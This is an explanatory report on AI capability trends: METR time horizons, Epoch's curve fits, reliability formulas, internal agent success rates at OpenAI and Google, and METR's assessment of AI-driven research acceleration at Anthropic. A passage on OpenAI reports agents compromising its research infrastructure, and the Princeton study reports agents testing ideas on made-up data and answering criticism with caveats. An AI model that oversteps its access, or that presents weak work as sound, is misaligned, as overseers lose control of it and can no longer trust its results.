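Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The first was a straight line. The second used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Companies train reasoning models to work through a problem in steps before answering, and OpenAI released the first one in late 2024. The third was a line with at most one bend, placed where it best fitted the data. The other five curves get steadily steeper. The mildest steepens only slightly, while the most extreme reaches infinity on a specific date.

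A flexible curve can always fit past data, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early AI models, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated. It also checked whether leaving out a few data points changed which curve predicted best.

On the first three measures, the pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. This pattern is a change from one exponential to a faster one rather than superexponential growth. But several of the steepening curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine the exact growth rate.

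A single straight line fit best on WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't focused training on working under such limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest. Epoch doubts that the acceleration is as general as three results out of four might suggest.

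The test was also much better suited to finding acceleration than a slowdown. The five smooth curves could only get steeper, so only the options made of straight-line pieces could have shown slower progress in recent models. None of the eight options could level off at a ceiling.

### Whether progress has sped up again

Mythos came out shortly before Epoch published its test. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, it showed about six months' worth of progress in two months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists four possible reasons. First, the result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up after falling behind. Second, Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it can't repeat at every release. Third, the model could have learned general skills that help with tasks of any length. Fourth, AI could be speeding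 up Anthropic's research. Todd found the first two most plausible, and outside estimates of Mythos's score on Epoch's index put it on the existing trend.

The usual argument for superexponential growth in METR's measure is that planning and recovering from mistakes are general skills, so a system that can do both on a project of several weeks should also be able to handle one of several months. A reader of Todd's article objected that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a project that takes years.

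By November the evidence came from more than one model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the scores turn upward around October 2025 and include three models Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without those three, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. So the best evidence for a second acceleration comes from one company and from models that outsiders can't test.

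### The logistic hypothesis

Ge and colleagues think the same data could equally show growth that is about to level off. METR fitted an S-shaped curve in its original paper and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the 15 record-setting models up to November 2025 and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025.

They also propose a more detailed model, in which progress comes from two technologies that multiply each other:

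horizon = *c* × base(*t*) × (1 + *g* × reasoning(*t*))

In this formula, *t* is the release date, and *c* and *g* are constants. "Base" is the ability of the underlying model, which depends on its size and training data. "Reasoning" is the ability added by training a model to work in steps, and it is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own logistic curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for base and June 2026 for reasoning. Reasoning would have become the main source of growth just as improvement in base models began to slow, which made overall growth look like one continuous exponential.

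Ge and colleagues compare the curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve's horizons and METR's.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

If the horizons are in minutes, like METR's, the single logistic curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18.

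That result is less decisive than it sounds, because squared errors in minutes give nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 10 percent gives a squared error of 289, while predicting zero for a model with a four-minute horizon gives only 16. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues also fitted the single logistic curve by minimising the same error the table reports, so it was bound to do well there.

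They acknowledge this and call the comparison unfair. They also point out that their models have more adjustable parameters and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. Their assumption that base and reasoning multiply still needs checking, and they left out other sources of progress.

A more basic problem for the single curve is that the doubling time fell in 2024, whereas a logistic curve's doubling time lengthens from the start. Multiplying a fixed set of logistic curves together doesn't solve this, because the product's doubling time also lengthens. Ge and colleagues prove that when the curves' inflection points are spread out, such a product grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection point, but its growth rate falls each time another component flattens. Growth can speed up only when a new component is added, as reasoning is in their model.

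### How the logistic curves have fared since

o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after June 2025, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's old tasks. A logistic curve's inflection point lies at half its ceiling, so the ceiling of the single logistic curve must be around three and a half hours. GPT-5's horizon was 55 percent longer on the new tasks, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to between five and six hours. This adjusted ceiling is near the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, and METR's estimate for Mythos is about three times as high, so this particular curve was wrong within months.

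The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit, has a horizon of 173 minutes. Doubling that every 196 days gives a little over six hours in July 2026. The reasoning curve is near its halfway point by then and the base curve should be almost flat, so the total could roughly double again, to about 13 hours. Mythos had already passed 13 hours in March, although the change of tasks could account for the difference.

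METR's horizons can't show whether growth flattened after July, because its tasks no longer give reliable results for the strongest models. The ECI shows no sign of flattening so far, since GPT-6 Astra's September score was in line with the previous pace. But two months is a short time to detect a slowdown that begins gradually.

### Why early data can't settle the matter

A logistic curve with a much higher ceiling would fit everything METR has measured since 2024. The growth rate of a logistic quantity *x* with ceiling *K* is:

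growth rate = initial rate × (1 − *x*/*K*)

When the quantity is at a tenth of its ceiling (*x*/*K* = 0.1), it still grows at 90 percent of its initial rate. The table assumes an initial doubling time of four months. The third row gives what the doubling time would be if the growth rate stayed constant from that point.

| Share of the ceiling reached | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
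| Growth rate, compared with the start | 99% | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Doubling time at that rate, in months | 4.04 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 8 |
| Months until half the ceiling | 27 | 17 | 13 | 6 | 0 |

The last row follows from the ratio of *x* to the distance left to the ceiling *K*, *x*/(*K* − *x*), which doubles every four months throughout the growth. The ratio rises from 1/9 at a tenth of the ceiling to 1 at half the ceiling. This ninefold increase takes 3.17 doublings, or 12.7 months.

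A quantity on a logistic curve can be 13 months from its inflection point when its doubling time has lengthened only from 4 months to 4.4. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months. That interval would hardly exclude a curve already at a quarter of its ceiling and six months from its inflection point.

Waiting a year may not be enough to tell an exponential from a logistic curve. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours today and the logistic curve levels off at 160 hours, though nobody knows the real ceiling. After six months the exponential would reach 45 hours and the logistic curve 38, a gap far smaller than the change that METR's new tasks made to its estimate for GPT-5. After a year they would reach 128 and 75 hours. Both values would still fit inside a confidence interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, whose upper bound is more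 than 12 times its lower bound. Results from several successive models, measured on tasks long enough to challenge them, could distinguish the two curves sooner than any single result.

### Whether growth will flatten without new methods

People can't settle the matter from the curves, so they argue about what drives progress. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, progress with current methods must stop short of that level. But we could infer little from this about when METR's curve should bend, because models could complete very long programming tasks and still lack much of what people can do.

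Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, makes a claim that is easier to test. He expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reason to expect this is that the recent speed-up relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Companies could increase the computing power used for it very quickly because it began as a small part of training. A stage that uses 1 percent of the computing budget can grow a hundredfold before it uses the whole budget. Once it uses half, it can only double, and after that it can grow only as fast as the budget.

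This kind of slowdown needn't end exponential growth. If the doubling time went back to seven months, a 16-hour horizon would reach about 52 hours in a year, compared with 128 hours if it doubled every four months. Forecasts for the next few years would change a lot, but the line on METR's chart would still be straight, only less steep.

The main reply is that new methods have so far arrived in time. Todd points out that Epoch's faster trend began in early 2024, just when people were saying that progress from larger training runs was stalling. Ge and colleagues agree that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but they see no guarantee that this will continue. The record is encouraging but short, and reasoning is the only such breakthrough included in Ge and colleagues' model.

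Mythos also casts some doubt on the assumption that progress in base models has flattened. Todd notes that it costs about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times larger. If the extra size explains much of its lead, then making base models larger was still improving them well after November 2024, when their progress supposedly passed its inflection point. But a company can't make its models five times larger every few months, so this would be stronger evidence that progress will continue than that it will continue at the same speed.

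## Comparing test results with real work

METR's trend describes how fast models improve on METR's tasks, at a success rate of 50 percent. Few employers would accept that rate from unsupervised work, and few jobs are as tidy as METR's tasks. Both differences reduce the length of job that an agent can do alone. The effect of requiring a higher success rate is easier to calculate than the effect of less tidy work.

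### From 50 percent to 99 percent

Toby Ord suggested a simple rule for this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A long task has many steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt. Suppose the risk of failure is the same for every minute of the task, counted in the time a person would need. The chance of success then falls exponentially with length, in the same way that a radioactive material decays:

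chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour finishes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Solving the formula for *t* gives the longest task on which the agent reaches a required success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

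For a success rate of 80 percent, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The table applies the rule to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last two rows show how many months it would take until the agent's successors could do 16-hour tasks at the higher success rate.

| Required success rate | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
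| Share of the 50% horizon | 1 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| Horizon | 16 hours | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 26 min | 14 min | 1.4 min |
| Wait if horizons double every 4 months | 0 | 6.5 | 11 | 24 | 38 |
| Wait if horizons double every 7 months | 0 | 11 | 19 | 43 | 66 |

Under this rule, a stricter standard delays everything by a fixed number of months but doesn't change the doubling time. METR's measurements are consistent with the claim about doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the renamed version of METR's first time-horizon paper, found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

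But the measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's rule predicts. In that paper, the 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, while the rule predicts about three times. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes and its 50% horizon at no less than 16 hours, which is at least five times as long. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, which would still be less than the 5 hours and 9 minutes the rule predicts.

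So agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant risk would imply, given how well they do on long ones. One explanation is that the risk falls as a task goes on. An agent might be most likely to go wrong early, by misreading the instructions for example, and fairly safe once it has made a good start. Researchers can allow for this by adding a shape parameter, κ, to the formula:

chance of success = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

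The constant *s* sets the time scale. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and declines if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Hamilton that found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The two METR figures for Mythos imply a κ of about 0.69, if we take its 50% horizon to be exactly 16 hours. Ord has also changed his mind, and now thinks that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

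But the same pattern can appear when the risk never changes during any task. Imagine an agent that has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. It would finish 45 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of two-hour tasks. If those were two stages of one job, the agent would have a 55 percent chance of failing in the first hour and only a 21 percent chance in the second. The risk appears to fall because the agent fails nearly all the tasks that don't suit it in the first hour, leaving mostly tasks that are easier for it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that results from many different tasks can't separate these two explanations, and that repeated runs are needed.

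METR's repeated runs fit the second explanation rather well, since GPT-5 solved some of the two-hour tasks every time and others never. A user who learns which jobs suit such an agent can get a success rate much higher than 50 percent, while running it again on the wrong job will mostly waste money. Four independent tries at 50 percent each would give a 94 percent chance of at least one success, but real agents gain less from repeated tries because their chance of success differs between tasks.

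None of these formulas can be trusted to estimate a 99% horizon. From the same two figures for Mythos, METR's logistic curve gives about 4 minutes and the formula with κ gives about 2. Ord's original rule, which uses only the 50% horizon, gives 14 minutes. METR says it has too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

### Marcus's objection to the 50% standard

When METR added Mythos to its chart in May 2026, people worried that the model had "broken" the chart by solving nearly everything on it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus answered that it had done so only at the arbitrary level of 50 percent success, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80 percent and more at 95. He called reliability the key problem with generative AI and complained that a chart of 50 percent success doesn't address it at all. He also pointed out that software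 engineers oversee projects lasting months or years.

The 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that nobody checks. That doesn't necessarily make the trend misleading, because the 80% horizon has grown at almost the same rate. A more serious limitation is that we have no data on the 95% or 99% horizons. They might be growing at the same pace, but nobody has shown that they are.

How much reliability a job needs depends on whether someone checks the result, as one reader replied to Marcus. Suppose a job would take you four hours and you can check the agent's attempt in 20 minutes. Checking takes a twelfth of the time you might save, so the agent is worth trying if it succeeds more than one time in twelve and its failures do no other harm. If nobody checks, and an unnoticed failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the agent has to succeed 99 percent of the time to break even.

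This is why an agent can be extremely useful long before it is autonomous. In an internal OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Yet their agents were failing on more than half of the jobs that take a few hours.

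### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

That failure rate comes from the jobs OpenAI's researchers actually give their agents, so the sample differs from METR's in almost every respect. OpenAI first published such data in *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

The tasks were requests that members of OpenAI's research organisation, including infrastructure builders and managers, made to coding agents in the course of their work, rather than tasks designed for a test. An AI classifier judged whether each one had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people doing most of its shorter tasks. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and dropped points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its trend graph.

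Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report with an updated method and estimates of how often agents finish a task on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
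| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35 percent of requests to launch one and 25 percent of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports success rates of 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building environments for training and testing models. In broader categories, the rates from August to October were 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI's researchers also found that work that looks finished can need a lot of correction.

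In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be true even though OpenAI's agents fail most jobs of four to eight hours, because the claim is only that the system can do some tasks that take days.

Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September as a model for real-world coding and office work (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The chart covers a single period, so it shows the level of performance but no trend. By Naam's reading, Google's agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar division of labour to OpenAI's, with AI automating some parts of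 AI research while people stay involved.

### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Naam bases his criticism of the best-known charts on this company data. He compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time inside the companies with forecasts of this 80% horizon. The forecasts were made by converting ECI scores into METR horizons, at five points per doubling. The measured horizon is nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The forecasts are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times for OpenAI, so they must have been around six and nine hours.

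The original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overshoots by more than a hundredfold. Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than either forecast predicted.

Part of this gap, but not all of it, comes from extending METR's results beyond what METR has measured. Using the measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, the ratio is still about 12 for OpenAI and 21 for Google. These ratios don't depend on converting from ECI points, but they are probably too low, since both companies had newer models by the autumn.

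A second part may come from who did the timing, given estimates that specialists are up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If the companies' estimates reflect how long their own specialists would take, a job that METR would rate at ten hours could count as one hour at OpenAI. A full tenfold correction would cut Naam's ratios to 3.3 and 4.1. But OpenAI describes its figure only as the estimated time a human would take, so the right correction could be much smaller. Naam responds that his ratios are well above ten anyway.

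Ambiguous tasks could matter even more, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. Some requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to meet, so even the best agent fails them. For example, an imaginary agent's results on possible tasks might follow METR's formula, with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Its measured horizons change as follows when some of the requests are impossible:

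| Share of impossible requests | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured 50% horizon | 4 h | 3 h 36 min | 3 h 12 min | 2 h 48 min | 2 h 24 min |
| Measured 80% horizon | 60 min | 45 min | 30 min | 15 min | none |

If 15 percent of requests are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by three quarters and the 50% horizon by less than a third. If 20 percent are impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80 percent of the time, so this imperfect one falls short of 80 percent at every task length. Naam adjusts OpenAI's number for impossible requests and says his conclusions hardly change, but an error of five percentage points in their share can halve or double the result.

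It's fair to count some of these failures against the agent, since vague requests are part of the job and a good colleague would ask what was meant. This doesn't apply to requests that nobody could meet, which would hold back a human worker just as much.

### Is the gap widening?

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check on Naam's claim about the trend. In October, agents succeeded on 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas in March they had succeeded on 23 percent of tasks half as long. At those success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

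We can also fit METR's logistic formula to the two groups of tasks, treating every task as taking 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other (the geometric midpoint of each group's range).

| Rough estimate from OpenAI's data | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

These are estimates from four numbers, and the 80% row extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks that are the shortest in the data. Its match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment. Still, the same agents look very different in the two rows. If horizons on tests doubled every four months, they grew about 3.4-fold between March and October. The gap between tests and OpenAI's real work would then have widened by about 30 percent at the 50% standard, but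 by 160 percent at the 80% standard.

So Naam's claim that the gap is widening quickly depends on the success rate he chose. His choice is reasonable for someone interested in autonomy. The slow growth at 80 percent could mean that agents are getting better at hard jobs without becoming dependable at easy ones, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to leave them unsupervised. But we would also see slow growth at 80 percent if a constant share of requests were impossible.

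Both trends are uncertain because the tasks researchers delegate have changed, which OpenAI warns may explain part of the improvement. Success rates will rise faster than ability if researchers have learned which jobs suit an agent, but more slowly if they give each better model harder and vaguer jobs. The September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which points to the second effect, although grouping tasks by length removes some of it.

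Naam's comparison also covers only the four months from June to October, a very short period for judging an exponential. At a pace of one doubling every four months, test horizons would have doubled only once in that time. Those months were also unusual for OpenAI. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and in August it restricted work involving GPT-6 Astra. This may have delayed its researchers' access to better agents, so a slow summer at OpenAI is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

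The evidence that AI systems perform worse on real work than on tests is stronger than the evidence that they are improving more slowly on it. At a 50% success rate, Mythos could complete METR tasks that take people at least 16 hours, about seven times the rough October estimate for real tasks at OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, the ratio is 12 or more. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a constant tenfold gap delays a forecast by 13 months, as worked out earlier, and Naam's 33-fold gap delays it by 20. The delay would grow only if the gap widened.

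### What tests leave out

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between benchmark tasks and real work. Most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with results that are easy to verify. Lee points out that a task in a workplace often depends on other tasks and other people. The goal can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

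For its first time-horizon study, METR's researchers read through failed runs and found that newer models were much better at using tools and recovering from mistakes. The models still struggled in what METR called "messier" environments, where an agent gets no clear feedback or has to look for information it needs. In its November 2026 update, METR found a similar weakness on tasks that need judgement.

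*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), summarised in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested a much messier job. A team based at Princeton University asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. The team gave frontier agents those questions, thousands of dollars of credit and computing power, and six days to work. The researchers who had supplied the questions then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

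The agents' failures had little to do with running out of time or money. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their credit for AI models unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. They came up with some research directions that impressed the reviewers, tested them on poor or made-up data, and then dropped them. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. The AI reviewers they consulted spotted many of the same problems as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than doing better research.

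Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the reviewers had spent months on these problems, and the agents could not have found an answer online. The failures also suggest that a longer time horizon might not be enough for this kind of work, because an agent that could write code for a month without a mistake would still produce a bad paper if it abandoned its best idea on the first day.

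### Trials with software developers

Another way to compare tests with real work is to measure whether people finish their work sooner with AI. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools, and the developers took 19 percent longer on those tasks.

The developers didn't notice the slowdown. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by about 20 percent. This is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much faster AI makes them. The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. AI was also unlikely to help this group much, because they knew their projects better than any model could, and the models of the time, such as Claude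 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of only about an hour on METR's much tidier tasks.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero change.

The bigger problem was that the trial probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made developers who disliked working without AI even less likely to sign up. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't easily tell how much of their time each task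 had taken.

METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered its data too weak to say by how much and decided to redesign the experiment.

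## Estimating how much AI speeds up its own development

METR's trials tested how much AI speeds up ordinary programming. A speedup matters more inside an AI company, because the researchers there are building the next AI model. If that model makes them faster, they can build its successor sooner, and the successor may speed them up further. In the extreme case, this loop becomes recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

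AI companies already use their own models for research, so part of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development exists today. How much this speeds up progress depends on how much more research gets done when researchers work faster, and on how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

A company can make a better model by using more training compute or by using it more efficiently. Multiplying the two gives what researchers call effective compute:

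effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

If a company makes its training methods five times as efficient and also uses four times as much training compute, effective compute rises twentyfold.

Improving software efficiency takes both labour and experiment compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Economists often combine two such inputs with a Cobb-Douglas formula:

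research output = labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents here are assumptions. They add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the output. If AI lets researchers come up with ideas ten times as fast but they get no extra computing power to test them, output rises by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5.

Capability speeds up by less than that because part of its growth comes from training compute. The table assumes that software and training compute used to contribute equally to this growth, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate.

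| Labour uplift | 2× | 4× | 10× | 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress | 1.5× | 2.1× | 3.5× | 12.6× |
| Pace of capability progress | 1.2× | 1.6× | 2.3× | 6.8× |

AI can do a large share of the work and still give a small labour uplift. Suppose researchers spend 30 percent of their time writing code. If AI wrote all of it instantly, they would finish the same work in 70 percent of the time, an uplift of only about 1.4. If bottleneck tasks that AI can't speed up used to take a tenth of researchers' time, they cap the uplift at ten, however fast everything else becomes.

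The formula also overestimates research output at the extremes. It implies that enough labour could produce any amount of research with a single chip. But the value of some ideas only becomes clear in large experiments, so extra labour may add very little once all the machines are in use.

### When the loop sustains itself

As researchers use up the easy ideas, each further improvement takes more work. We can add this to the model with one more number, *b*:

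growth rate of software efficiency = research output / (software efficiency)^*b*

The larger *b* is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

Suppose that AI does all the research labour and the company's stock of chips stays the same. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI labour, so research output rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If each doubling takes 1.3 times as much research as the one before, it arrives in 11 percent less time, and growth is superexponential. But if each doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the one before, it takes 9 percent longer, and progress slows down.

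In this model, growth is superexponential when *b* is smaller than the exponent on labour, so full automation isn't enough by itself. More chips for experiments would make the condition easier to meet. While people still do part of the research, the uplift depends on which tasks each new model takes over, so it can rise faster or slower than software efficiency. In a July 2026 note for METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a fuller model of whether such feedback could sustain itself.

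### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The numbers needed for such a model are mostly company secrets. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had what it called unprecedented access to Anthropic's data. METR saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

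METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything would soon hinder further acceleration. To answer the first question, it relied heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic combines about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with Epoch's public data. Few scores connect the internal and public parts, so a model's AECI score isn't comparable with its score on the public index. To look for a change in pace, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

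METR's ratio for the period since October 2025 was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one. The company had already published a figure of 1.7 in its technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

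METR's overall judgement, the rough doubling with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, is based on more than this index. It covers only well-specified tasks and compares the current pace with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team shares this judgement, though some disagreement remains.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks AI probably accounts for most of the current speed-up, and Infobae reports a very uncertain estimate of about 80 percent. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added 80 percent of the original pace and everything else 20 percent. Other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

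People at Anthropic still run the research, and METR learned that AI mostly helps by assisting them, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. METR also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

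Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

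METR's estimate also bears on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, which includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that it already had. METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't show by itself whether Anthropic has met the threshold, because 2 is well inside the estimate's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

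METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, covers an earlier period. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also said that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

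### Cotra's tenfold labour uplift

Cotra's main argument is that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. She works for METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Cotra applies the model above in reverse. Since training compute grew no faster than before, software progress must account for the whole speed-up. She estimates that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which follows if software used to supply between two thirds and half of all progress. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain, she uses a wider range of 2 to 3.

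She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which makes both exponents 0.5. Research output then grows with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

Cotra also adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that progresses faster uses up its easy ideas faster, while its human workforce keeps growing at about the old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace.

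Suppose research output previously had to double every year to keep software progress steady. At three times that pace, the company would need three doublings in one year, so its research output would have to grow eightfold. If hiring and new machines still provided the usual doubling, AI would have to provide the remaining factor of four. With an exponent of 0.5, the labour uplift would have to grow 16-fold over the year. Over four months it would grow about two and a half times, from 4 to 10 or from 9 to 23.

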